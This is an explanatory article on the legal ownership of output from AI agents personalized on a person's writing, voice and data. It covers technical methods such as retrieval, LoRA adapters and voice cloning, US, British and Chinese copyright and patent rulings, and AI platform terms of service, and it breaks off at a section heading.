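# Who Owns the Output of AI Agents Personalized on an Individual's Data and Style

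## What a personalized agent is made of and who can claim its output

A personalized agent is an AI system fitted to one person's data so that it writes, speaks or decides as that person would. It is built on a general model, usually a large language model, which a company has trained on a large body of text to continue any passage plausibly. Personalization adds material from the individual, such as emails, reports and voice recordings. The agent can then produce work that the person never did, and several parties may have a reason to claim it. No single law settles these claims. Copyright, patent, employment, contract and privacy law each cover part of the matter, and the answers differ between countries.

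The question drew wide public attention in China in April 2026, after a gaming and media company in Shandong province built an AI replacement for an HR specialist who had left. The company used the specialist's chat logs, work documents and habits to build it, as City News Service reported in *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026). The clone greeted staff with "Hello, I am the digital avatar of former employee (XX)". Its duties were routine questions, spreadsheets, slides and calendar invitations, according to Hou (2026) in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*. The specialist had agreed to all this and found it "kind of fun", while a colleague called the clone "a bit dumb".

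Agreeing to the clone did not settle who owns it or what it makes. Brennan (2026), in *AI 'digital Twins' In The Workplace*, places such a system somewhere between personal data, skills and intellectual property, and asks who controls it. Part of the answer depends on how the company built it, because a system trained on data and one that looks things up store different things. The accounts suggest different designs. Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) describes training an avatar on the employee's data. Workers' Daily's *My Work Experience Was Developed Into a Skill Package* reproduces a greeting in which the clone offers replies based on documents from the employee's time at the company, which sounds more like a system that looks things up.

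### Six ways to fit an agent to a person

A language model's reply depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, all the text it is given before it replies. Most personalization methods change the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and voice cloning can do either. Engineers often combine several methods in one agent.

| Method | What goes in | What stays in storage | Where it usually sits | How to remove it |
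|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style description | Writing samples, or the person's own account of how they write | A page or less of text | An app's or account's settings | Delete the text |
| Retrieval | Reports, emails, transcripts | Full copies of the documents and a search index | A laptop, the employer's server or the platform | Delete the document and its index entry |
| Memory | Conversations with the assistant | Short notes about the user | The user's account | Delete the note; the conversation may need separate deletion |
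| Skill file | Chat logs, documents, interviews | Written instructions | Any computer on which someone installs it | Delete every copy |
| Fine-tuning | From about eight texts to thousands | An adapter, a file of numbers | A laptop, the employer's server or the platform | Delete the adapter; removing one text means training again |
| Voice clone | Seconds to hours of speech | A voice sample or a retrained speech model | The cloning service | Delete the clone, and the recordings separately |

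The simplest method is to describe the person's style in a paragraph of the prompt, such as short sentences, conclusion first and no exclamation marks. The person or a model can write it. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) tested a version in which a model read up to ten of a blogger's posts, wrote a profile of their tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and rhetorical habits, and then wrote new posts from the profile alone. Such a profile describes someone's writing without containing any of it, so the person has little to point to as a copy. Many users paste in writing samples instead, which puts the person's actual sentences in the prompt, and these can appear in the reply.

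Retrieval keeps the person's documents in a searchable store. Software converts each document and each new request into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and copies the documents closest to the request into the prompt. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) presents an email assistant that searches a user's past mail this way. With retrieval alone, its models got the personal details right but largely missed the user's manner of writing. The store holds verbatim copies of texts in which someone probably already has rights. It is also the easiest component to correct, because searches can no longer find a document once it and its index entry are deleted.

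Stored memory reaches the prompt in a similar way, but nobody has to assemble it. During ordinary conversations, the assistant writes short notes (for example, that the user covers the energy sector, wants figures in a table, and distrusts forecasts beyond two years), and software inserts the relevant ones into later prompts. The notes are usually tied to an account, so employees who use the company's account leave their notes behind when they leave the job, but the employer cannot easily reach notes in an employee's private account.

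A skill file is closer to a handbook. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and instructions. The agent loads only the description at startup and reads the instructions when a task calls for them. The tool in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which set off the Chinese debate over employee clones, turns chat logs, emails and documents into such a folder. One part records how the person works, including standards and rules of thumb, and another records how the person communicates. A user can read the files, correct a line, return to an earlier version or delete everything. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the result reproduces anyone faithfully. The person modelled need not take part. The software in *mimeo* (2026) needs only a name and finds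 the public material itself. Because a skill is a folder of text, anyone with a copy can pass it on.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the person's own texts. Changing every weight is expensive, so personal systems often use an adapter. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large table of weights W as it was and adds a correction made from two thin tables, A and B:

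W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

The rank, r, sets how thin the tables are, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Training adjusts only A and B, which at rank 8 together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many as W. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) uses this arrangement, with a separate rank-8 adapter for each user and all personal documents kept on the user's own machine. The base model is the same for everyone, and each user's personalization is stored in one small file.

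Deleting the adapter file restores the original model. Removing a single email's influence is harder because it is spread through all the numbers in the file, and the reliable way to do it is to train a new adapter without that email. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also merged their adapters into the base weights before use. Merging leaves no separate personal file to delete, so removal means discarding the merged model.

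An adapter can also contain the person's text in recoverable form. Jung and An (2026), in *SeenRef*, trained adapters on up to eight short comments per author, each paired with a bulleted summary. Given the summary of a comment from its training set, an adapter returned the comment word for word in 46.4 percent of cases. A looser test counted any output that repeated 100 consecutive characters of a training text. The default adapters, trained for four to seven passes through the data, did this in 95.5 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent for adapters stopped after two passes. Whether an adapter amounts to a copy of someone's writing may therefore depend on a training setting that the person never sees.

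*Voice cloning*, a guide from ElevenLabs, one of the main providers, distinguishes two kinds of clone. An instant clone keeps a recording and uses it as a reference each time the system speaks, without changing the model's weights. A professional clone fine-tunes the speech model on the recordings. ElevenLabs customers cannot download either kind. Other software can use the clone through the customer's account, but rebuilding it elsewhere requires the original audio.

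### How little data it takes

*Panza* is the usual starting point. Nicolicioiu and colleagues had a model turn each of a user's old emails into an instruction that might have produced it, then trained the model to write the email from the instruction. Training on 25 emails reached about 90 percent of the best score for overlap with what the user had written. Training on 75 to 100, a few weeks' worth in most office jobs, roughly matched training on all the mail available. When people who knew the supposed writers read the emails, they suspected a machine had written 8 of 25 from models trained on 75 messages and 6 of 25 genuine ones, though this test was small.

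Jung and An have since trained adapters on only eight texts per author. A model reduced comments by 294 Korean Wikipedia contributors to bullet points, and each author's adapter turned the bullet points back into a comment. In 70.6 percent of cases, the result scored closer to the author's original than the version from another author's adapter did. The adapters therefore captured some individual style, but their output was still much less similar to the author's other texts than the author's own writing was. Part of what they had learned was the general tone of the forum.

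More text does not guarantee a better likeness. Chakravorty took 487 paragraphs from about 36 scientific papers by one author, set some aside for testing, and trained on the rest. Scores from the authorship classifier stayed between 0.51 and 0.53, near its dividing line. The adapter was better at removing the mannerisms of machine prose than at restoring the author's. Some of the papers had co-authors, which may have blurred the style and would complicate the rights.

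Imitating a writer through the prompt alone takes even less effort, but until recently it mostly failed. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models five samples from each of 400 everyday writers. The models came closer on emails and news articles than on blogs and forum posts. On Sawant's similarity scale, two texts by the same blogger scored 0.756 and texts by two unrelated bloggers scored 0.626. Imitations of a given blogger scored at most 0.508, so they were less like the blogger's writing than a stranger's was. Sawant used mid-sized open models, however, and stronger models have since improved. In Jung and An's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the adapters when given the same eight texts in its prompt, although the comments may have been in its original training data.

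A model can also imitate a writer successfully by copying. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models from late 2025 to write product reviews in the style of 100 reviewers, using three reviews by each as samples. Gemini 3 Pro passed as the reviewer 32.5 percent of the time, and no other model did better than 2.5 percent. But Gemini's reviews contained 743 sentences copied exactly from the samples under a simple prompt, and 690 under a prompt that forbade copying. The reviewers repeated themselves 58 times. Such output raises questions of infringement as well as ownership.

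Voice cloning needs the least data. Current systems can work from a clip of 3 to 10 seconds, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). For an instant clone, ElevenLabs sets a minimum of 10 seconds and recommends one to two minutes. For a professional clone, it recommends 30 to 180 minutes. OpenAI accepts samples of up to 60 seconds from approved customers, along with a recording of the speaker giving consent.

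Judgment is much harder to copy than a voice. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was given transcripts of two-hour interviews, about 6,500 words each, and answered survey questions as the interviewee. It scored 0.83, where 1 would mean matching people's answers as well as they match their own on a second try. With only age, sex and similar facts, the score was 0.74. But *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a large study in which digital twins, each built from more than 500 of a person's answers, had an average correlation of only 0.20 with that person. An agent may therefore sound like an expert well before it can match the expert's judgment, and clients who pay for that judgment may not notice.

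### Five things in dispute, four claimants

Arguments about who owns "the agent" tend to run together five different things.

- The source data: the emails, reports and recordings that go in. They exist before the agent does, and often already have an owner.
- The personal component: whatever the chosen method makes from that data, whether a style profile, a document store, a memory, a skill file, an adapter or a voice clone.
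- The output: the text, speech, images, code, advice or decisions that the agent produces in use.
- The person's identity: their name, voice and face, and perhaps a manner that others recognise.
- The income: what customers pay for any of this.

A right to one component of a personalized agent does not include rights to the others. A company may own every report an analyst wrote and still have no right to imitate her voice. A speaker may hold all the rights to her voice and its recordings but be unable to move the voice clone out of the service that made it. Possession matters a lot in practice because whoever holds a component can keep using it during a dispute.

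Four parties often claim a personalized agent's output. The person modelled supplied the material and the likeness. The employer paid for much of the work used to build the agent, and often has a contract that covers it. The user wrote the request that produced a particular output. The platform, the company behind the underlying model or the cloning service, provides the technology and sets its terms of use. One party can fill several of these roles. For example, a novelist who trains an adapter on her own drafts at home is both the person modelled and the user, and no employer is involved.

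Their claims rest on copyright, patents, trade secrets and the right of publicity. Copyright lets its owner stop others from copying original expression, such as the wording of a report, but not the facts or ideas in it. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for twenty years from filing, in return for publishing how it works. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it, and the law protects it only while its holder takes reasonable care to keep it secret. The right of publicity is a person's right to control commercial use of their name, voice, likeness or identity. In the United States it comes mainly from state law, while many other countries rely on privacy or personality rights to similar effect.

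An assignment transfers a right to someone else, while a licence only permits its use. An analyst who assigns the copyright in a report normally needs the new owner's permission to reprint it. If she licenses the report instead, she keeps the copyright and can license it to others unless the first licence is exclusive.

Copyright applies mostly to the source data and the output, trade secret law to the component, and the right of publicity to identity. No special law covers the income, so a claim to a share of it usually has to rest on a right in one of the other four things or on a contract.

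### The case of Ines

Take an invented analyst, Ines. Her employer fits an agent to 600 of her reports and emails and to two hours of her recorded calls. The agent writes briefings in her manner, and the employer sells them to clients for $5,000 a month. Ines wrote none of the briefings. Her contract, the platform's terms and the place where she works may all change the result, so the questions are best taken in this order:

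1. Can anyone own the briefings at all, given that a machine wrote them?
2. What do the platform's terms give to its customer, and what does the platform keep?
3. Which of the reports, the emails, the personal component and the briefings belong to the employer?
4. What control does Ines have over her voice and her face?
5. Does she have any over her writing style and her name?
6. What happens to the agent when she leaves?
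7. What should she and her employer have agreed before anyone built it?
8. Who deserves the credit and the money?

Ines's employer has more data than it needs to build the agent. Six hundred documents are several times what Nicolicioiu and colleagues used for a convincing email writer, and emails are among the kinds of writing that models imitate best. Two hours of calls are within the range ElevenLabs advises for a professional clone, but calls include other speakers, and separating the voices leaves flaws that the clone picks up. ElevenLabs also lets customers make professional clones only of their own voices, so Ines would have to create the clone and share it. The agent is least likely to have captured her judgment. The employer fills two of the four claimant roles because its staff also type the requests. It holds the source files, gets the briefings first and is paid the $5,000. Ines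 starts with her identity, and to claim anything more she needs a right under the law or a contract.

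## Checking whether anyone can own the output

Personalized agents produce mostly text, so the first check is copyright. In the United States, and in most countries that have considered the matter, copyright protects only what a human created. This human authorship requirement is awkward to apply to a personalized agent, because the output sounds like a particular person who did not write it. Wolters Kluwer's *Who Owns Outputs Generated with AI Twins?* gives the example of a user who asks a digital replica of a scholar for a 1,000-word article. The article might belong to the scholar, the user or nobody. Theories about the purpose of copyright can support ownership by the scholar or the user, but "nobody" is closest to how American authorities now apply the law.

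### A machine cannot be the author

The leading American case began in 2019, when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". On the form he wrote that a machine had created it autonomously, as the law firm Sterne Kessler recounts in *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*. He named his own system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused the application. A federal district court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2023, as did the D.C. Circuit appeals court in 2025.

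*Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a U.S. Copyright Office brief from a later case, explains that the appeals court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and after the author's death some rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. Rules like these make sense only if the author is human, so the court held that a work is eligible for copyright only if a human authored it "in the first instance". Earlier courts had turned down claims over a monkey's photographs, a wildflower garden and messages that a publisher attributed to spiritual beings.

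On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal, Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. That ended the case and left the appeals court's ruling in place. The Supreme Court took no position on the human authorship requirement and could still consider it in a later case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

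The question was easy in Thaler's case because he had said that no human contributed to the picture. Several people usually contribute to a personalized agent's output. One person's documents went into the agent, another person typed the request, and a third may have corrected the result.

### Why a prompt is not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) addresses how much a human must contribute for AI output to be copyrightable. The Office concluded that prompts alone do not make the user an author, at least with the technology generally available in January 2025.

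It relies on copyright's distinction between expression and ideas. The Supreme Court has described the author as the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. The user describes what they want in a prompt, and the system chooses the words, shapes or sounds. The user has therefore supplied an idea, even if a detailed one.

To illustrate this, the Office used Google's Gemini to generate a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The image showed the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" specified in the prompt. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the system filled them in. It also added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

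Disputes between humans support the same conclusion. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data. She wrote none of the code, and the court held that she was not an author. In *Andrien*, a man assembled a set of maps and had a printer rescale and print them. He was the author because he had directed the work in detail and the printer did not change its substance. The person giving directions counts as the author only if the helper's contribution is rote or mechanical. An agent that drafts a briefing from a two-line request does much more than the printer did.

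Revising a prompt many times does not make the user an author of the output. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected the theory that hard work alone can earn copyright, and the Copyright Office compared revising a prompt to rolling the dice again. Choosing the best output does not make the user an author either. The law professor Daniel Gervais gave the Office the example of a customer who goes into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance, and finds a painting that fits the idea but did not paint it.

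The Office also rejected the idea that an agent could be treated as an employee. Under US law, an employer is the legal author of what employees write as part of their jobs, but an AI system cannot produce such a work because it is not an author and cannot enter into a contract.

The conclusion on prompts depends partly on the technology, as the Office acknowledged. Its main examples came from image generators that ignored some of their instructions, while current language models follow long instructions much more closely. A user who specifies the argument, the order of the points and most of the phrasing has a better claim to authorship today than the cat example suggests. Personalized agents tend to weaken the user's claim, and more so the better they work, because companies fit them to one person so that nobody has to specify much. A request for this month's gas briefing "in her usual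 way" leaves almost every choice of words to the agent.

### Selecting, arranging and editing

A human can still get copyright protection by creatively selecting and arranging AI-generated material or by making creative changes to it. The U.S. Copyright Office recognizes both, but the copyright covers only what the human added.

The Office applied this to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that combined human-written text with images generated by Midjourney. It accepted the text and the choice and placement of text and images, but not the images themselves. A comparable case for a personalized agent might be an editor who picks 20 of its 60 market notes and orders them into a guide. A competitor could copy any single note, but not the editor's selection and order. Choosing and ordering only two or three items usually isn't enough for copyright protection.

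Edits to AI output can be copyrighted if they are original. The threshold is low. Rewriting a conclusion would normally meet it, but correcting a date or a spelling would not. A work does not lose copyright protection because a machine generated some of it. For example, a film with AI-generated special effects is still copyrightable, although the effects alone are not.

These rules do not specify how much human work is enough. *(Hu)Man VS. Machine* (2026) criticizes the authorities' earlier decisions because the authorities were open to registering works with sufficient human input but never defined the threshold. The 2025 report gives more examples but still leaves the question to case-by-case judgment.

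### Allen v. Perlmutter

The case most likely to test the position on prompts concerns "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a picture Jason Allen made with Midjourney that won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition in 2022. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's brief, he entered prompts at least 624 times, selected an image, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He then applied to register the whole picture without mentioning AI. The Office learned from press coverage that he had used AI and asked for his prompts, but he declined, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick.

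The Copyright Office accepted that Allen's edits contained new creative authorship. It offered to register the picture if he would disclaim the underlying image, but he refused, and the Office denied registration. In August 2025, Allen asked a federal court in Colorado to overturn the denial, arguing that he met the authorship requirements and that nobody could call a prize-winning work "garden variety", as IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports. He also compared Midjourney to a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court accepted a photographer as an author although a machine had made the picture.

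The Office replied that the photographer in that case had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light, whereas Allen's prompts described such things only in general terms. The Office seems right about the version of Midjourney that Allen used. At each step he could only accept or reject an image, and nothing in the record indicates that his first 623 prompts affected how the system handled the last one. The camera comparison would be stronger for a system that kept a draft and changed only what the user asked. The Office concedes in its brief that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which can do some of this.

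Allen's case was still undecided on July 7, 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared, and no ruling seems to have followed by early December. A ruling may settle less than both sides hope. The court reviews the Office's decision deferentially, so it could uphold the refusal simply because Allen would not disclaim the machine-made part.

### When the agent learned from the claimant's own writing

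Neither Thaler nor Allen had fitted a system to their own past work. A person whose work has been used this way can also base an argument on what the Copyright Office calls expressive inputs, which are works that a human puts into an AI system and that remain visible in the output. The Office treats them differently from prompts because they supply expression as well as an idea.

In the main example, *Rose Enigma*, the artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic image. The image kept the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems. The Copyright Office registered the human drawing as far as it was "clearly perceptible" in the result, and excluded the realistic lighting and texture. It refused to register *Suryast*, for which an applicant had used an app to apply the style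 of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to his own photograph. The photograph was also a human work, but it was no longer clearly visible in the image.

For an agent, the argument would be that the person's reports and emails are expressive works that narrow the range of what the agent is likely to write, and that without them it would produce something else. A comment to the Office from the Kernochan Center at Columbia Law School supports part of this argument, saying that a starting point supplied by the user constrains the system's autonomy and strengthens the case for human authorship.

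Tuning a model on a person's writing transfers patterns, not expression. The model may become more likely to use short sentences or put the conclusion first, but copyright does not generally protect such habits, just as it does not protect ideas. The Copyright Office gives the example of a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The result may resemble Shakespeare, but the system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. An adapter replaces the words "in the style of" with a file of numbers, and the system still determines those elements. Tuning also narrows the range of likely outputs, but this does not help a copyright claim much because the Office considers how much control the human had, not how predictable the result was.

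The reply is probably correct as a statement of law, but its factual premise does not always hold. Jung and An's adapters often repeated their training texts word for word, so some adapters store expression as well as patterns. An agent that uses retrieval may also repeat whole passages from the person's documents. In these cases the person's sentences are perceptible in the output, and copyright still protects them. A badly trained adapter that repeats its training data may therefore produce more protected text than a good one. Comparing the output with the source documents, passage by passage, shows whether any text was copied.

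The person modelled has the best claim when she uses the agent herself and gives it a draft. The Office mentions an author who uploads a first-person story and has the system convert it to the third person. Most of the author's sentences would remain, with slight changes in wording. An analyst who writes 400 words of notes and has her agent expand them has a similar claim to whatever remains of the notes. Because her claim comes from the notes, it would be the same if she had used an agent that wasn't personalized on her writing. The Office's examples concern a work put in to make one particular output, so how they apply to a model tuned on hundreds of texts remains untested.

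### A 1,000-word draft

Suppose an agent produces a 1,000-word article. It copies 300 words unchanged from the person's old reports, and an editor then rewrites 150 of the other words by hand. The agent wrote the remaining 550.

| Words | Source | Does US copyright protect them? | Who holds the right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Old reports, unchanged | Yes, if the passages are long enough to count as original expression | Whoever owns the old reports |
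| 150 | The editor's rewriting | Yes, if the changes go beyond corrections | The editor, or the editor's employer |
| 550 | The agent | No | Nobody |

The 300 words copied from the reports have the same copyright protection in the article as in the reports. The owner of the reports can stop others from copying them if they appear as three full paragraphs, but probably nobody can if they appear as 60 separate five-word phrases, because copyright does not cover short phrases. The person the agent is modelled on wrote these words but may not own them, since she may have written the reports as part of her job.

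The 150 rewritten words belong to the person who rewrote them, who may not be the person the agent is modelled on. The figures also depend on which words the editor changes. If the editor had instead rewritten 150 of the 300 carried-over words, the agent's share would rise from 550 words to 700. The editor would own only the changes, and would need permission from whoever owns the reports.

There may also be a thin copyright in the arrangement of the whole article. The editor's choices about which old passages to include and where to put them could qualify, but the agent's do not.

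An applicant registering the article would claim the edits and exclude the agent's text and the older material. Guan (2026) proposes sorting the human role in such works into conception, orchestration, curation and inscription, with records to support each. Whatever categories a company uses, it needs to keep the agent's first draft and the edited version, because the finished article does not show which words a human wrote.

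### Britain and China

Other countries would divide the same article differently. South Korea's guidance is close to the American position and extends copyright only to the parts that a human changed or added. British law has a separate rule for works that a computer generates without a human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who undertook the arrangements necessary for creating the work as its author, and protection lasts for 50 years from when the work was made.

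Under this rule, the 550 machine-written words could have an owner in Britain. The Act does not specify whether the person who made the arrangements is the company that built the agent, the user who typed the request or the platform that supplied the model. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court in London held that the author of the images on a video game's screen was the person who had designed the game and written its program, not the player, because the player had contributed nothing artistic. That reasoning favours whoever set up the personalized agent over a user who only sends it a request. It gives little support to a claim by the person the agent is modelled on, if that person supplied documents but arranged nothing.

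One weakness of the rule is that British law also requires a written work to be original. Courts now look for the author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to find without a human author. In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on whether to keep, clarify or remove the rule. Anyone relying on it should first check that it still applies to new works.

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat the user as the author. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court protected an image that the claimant had made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It found that he had selected more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, and that the image reflected his intellectual achievement and personal expression. American officials, by contrast, gave no weight to Allen's 624 prompts. The Beijing court still assumed that copyright requires a human author,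 and its ruling does not bind other courts. A later court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because the claimant could not document how she had shaped them. For a personalized agent, the Beijing approach would favour a user who guides the draft closely and can prove it. The person whose writing was used to personalize the agent would gain nothing from the ruling unless she was also that user.

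### Inventions

Agents can also propose inventions, for example when a company personalizes one on an engineer's notebooks and asks it for a better valve. Patent law requires a human inventor, as copyright requires a human author. Thaler challenged this rule too, with patent applications that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor, but a federal appeals court ruled against him in 2022. *The Final Word* (Schneider, 2026) describes the Supreme Court's copyright decision as the end of Thaler's efforts, at least for now.

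The test for inventorship is conception, meaning that an inventor must have formed in the mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Recognizing a problem or asking someone else to solve it is not enough. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its guidance on AI-assisted inventions, which had borrowed a test for joint inventors and asked whether a human had contributed significantly. The new guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or software, and applies the ordinary conception test to the people who use them.

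Personalizing the agent to the engineer does not satisfy this test. If the complete valve design was already in her notebooks, she conceived it, and the agent only found it. If the agent combined several of her old ideas into a design she had never thought of, the notebooks do not make her the inventor. She might become one by working out a missing part herself, but the patent would then have to rest on something she conceived. Copyright can leave someone owning 150 words out of 1,000, but patent law has no equivalent partial result when no human conceived anything in the claimed invention. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep dated records of what they asked, what the agent proposed and what they changed.

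### What it means when nobody owns the output

If nobody owns a text, anyone may copy it once it is public. A competitor can republish, translate or sell the 550 machine-written words without paying. In practice, a copier cannot easily tell which words nobody owns, and taking the whole article could infringe the rights in the other 450. Even a modest amount of human writing therefore discourages wholesale copying.

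Companies that sell agent output therefore depend mainly on secrecy and contract. A briefing sent to 30 clients under confidentiality terms may qualify as a trade secret, but one published on a public website does not. A contract can forbid clients to forward or resell the briefing even if no copyright exists. The contract binds only those who agreed to it, so the company can sue a client who leaks the briefing but may have no claim against a stranger who finds it online and reprints it.

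A clause in a sales contract that assigns "all copyright in the output" transfers nothing for text that has no copyright, although the seller can still promise to deliver the text and not to supply it to anyone else. A buyer who needs exclusive rights, such as a publisher, should ask which parts a human wrote.

If the agent composes the $5,000 briefings and Ines's employer sends them out unedited, nobody owns the copyright in most of the text in the United States. Her 600 reports and emails do not change that, because copyright does not protect the agent's resemblance to her writing. Passages repeated from her reports stay protected, but the copyright in them belongs to whoever owns the reports. If colleagues rewrite parts of a briefing, the copyright in the changes belongs to them or to the employer. In Britain, section 9(3) might give the employer the copyright in the rest, since it arranged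 for the agent to be built and used. Ines would gain from a copyright claim only if she wrote or edited part of a briefing herself and her contract left her the rights. The employer can still charge for the briefings, since clients pay to receive them early and in confidence, but its terms should forbid clients to pass them on.

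## Reading the platform's terms

Copyright leaves much of an agent's output without an owner, so contracts matter more, and the first contract is usually the one with the platform. Whoever opens the account accepts it before uploading a single document. Companies spread their terms over several documents and revise them often, so it helps to bring the same questions to each:

- Who gets the output, and what may they do with it?
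- What licence does the platform keep over uploads and over the clone?
- Who controls the tuned weights, and can the customer export them?
- May other people use the clone?
- What survives when someone deletes the agent or closes the account?
- Who answers for harm?

The answers depend on the kind of account. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each have one set of terms for individuals and another for businesses. The business terms also cover developers who use the API, the interface through which other software calls a model. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) covers particular features and overrides the company's other terms where they conflict. OpenAI last updated it on November 13.

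### Who gets the output

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force for individuals since January 1, the user owns the output, and OpenAI assigns to the user its "right, title, and interest, if any". Business customers get the same assignment, according to an August 2026 copy of their agreement kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service* use similar words.

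The important words are "if any". OpenAI can only assign rights it has, and under American law it has no copyright in machine-written text. In the 1,000-word article from the copyright check, the clause transfers no copyright in the 550 words the agent wrote, or in the 300 words copied from old reports, which OpenAI never owned.

The clause is still useful because it stops the platform from claiming the output later and gives the user any copyright that a country's law grants the platform. For example, a British court might decide that the platform owns the copyright in a computer-generated text because it made the arrangements necessary to create the text.

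Google makes a weaker promise in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), which cover developers who use its Gemini models. It "won't claim ownership" of generated content. A promise not to claim ownership does not transfer it, though *Google updates AI ToS, affirms user ownership of AI outputs* (Çelebi, 2024) treats a similar promise in Google's general terms as confirmation that users own the output. If the British court found that Google held the copyright, the user could rely on the promise against Google but would have no copyright to enforce against a competitor.

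Anthropic assigns its rights in the output only if the customer complies with its terms. Its consumer terms forbid relying on the service to give advice about securities or commodities. An analyst who wrote trading advice for clients on a personal Claude account would be in breach, and might not receive even the limited rights that Anthropic assigns.

A user can own the output and still not be free to sell it. OpenAI does not assign users its rights in the speech that ChatGPT produces in voice conversations, and allows only non-commercial use of it. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers may not use most preview products commercially or show their output to third parties, although Google exempts a list of models. A firm that sold briefings from a preview model outside that list would breach the terms regardless of who owned the briefings.

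Two of OpenAI's rules for individuals cause particular problems for personalized agents. Users may not present output as human-generated when it was not, yet a personalized agent is meant to write as its user would. Someone who signs the agent's unedited emails is at least close to breaking this rule. Users also may not use output about a person to make decisions that could materially affect that person, including employment decisions. An HR specialist's clone on a personal ChatGPT account could answer questions about holiday dates, but a manager could not use it to choose whom to hire.

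### What the platform may do with uploads

OpenAI and Anthropic may train their models on what individuals type and upload unless the user opts out. Even after an opt-out, Anthropic may train on conversations that the user rates and material that it flags for safety review. Someone who pastes fifty old emails into a personal account to teach the assistant a style may therefore be supplying training data. Users of both services also promise that they have the rights needed to provide the material, and an employee who uploads the firm's reports may not have those rights.

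Business customers get better terms. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI committed not to use their content to improve its services without their explicit consent. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content" from its commercial services. According to ConductAtlas, Google's 2026 terms allow it to use prompts and responses from the free tier of the Gemini API to improve its products, but not those from the paid tier. In the 2024 version, Google warned that human reviewers might read free-tier material and told developers not to submit anything confidential. A small firm that tests a free-tier agent on a colleague's emails is probably going against that warning.

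Users give away the most rights when they publish an agent. OpenAI lets users build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, from instructions and uploaded files, and share them with others. A consultant who loads a GPT with her articles and shares it has published a simple twin of herself. She also grants OpenAI a worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable licence to use, modify, distribute and promote the whole GPT, including the files. People who use the GPT also get a licence to copy, distribute and adapt any of her uploaded content that appears in its replies.

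Users may therefore gradually acquire permission to reuse much of the consultant's archive. She cannot end these licences by taking the GPT down. If she had assigned her rights in some of the articles to a magazine, she had no right to license those articles and would be responsible for doing so. OpenAI can also remove the GPT at any time without notice.

OpenAI's licence for faces is narrower. People can upload their likeness to Sora, OpenAI's video service, as a "cameo" for use in generated videos. OpenAI may then use the cameo to operate and promote its services, and other users may remix it on those services but not elsewhere. OpenAI forbids customers from reproducing anyone's voice or likeness without "express consent and all necessary rights".

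ElevenLabs relies more on its rule that customers may make professional clones only of their own voices. HeyGen and Synthesia (video avatars), Delphi (twins of experts) and Meta's personal agent Muse all have their own terms. A customer should ask the same questions about each, starting with whether the licence ends when the person withdraws their likeness.

### Who controls the tuned weights

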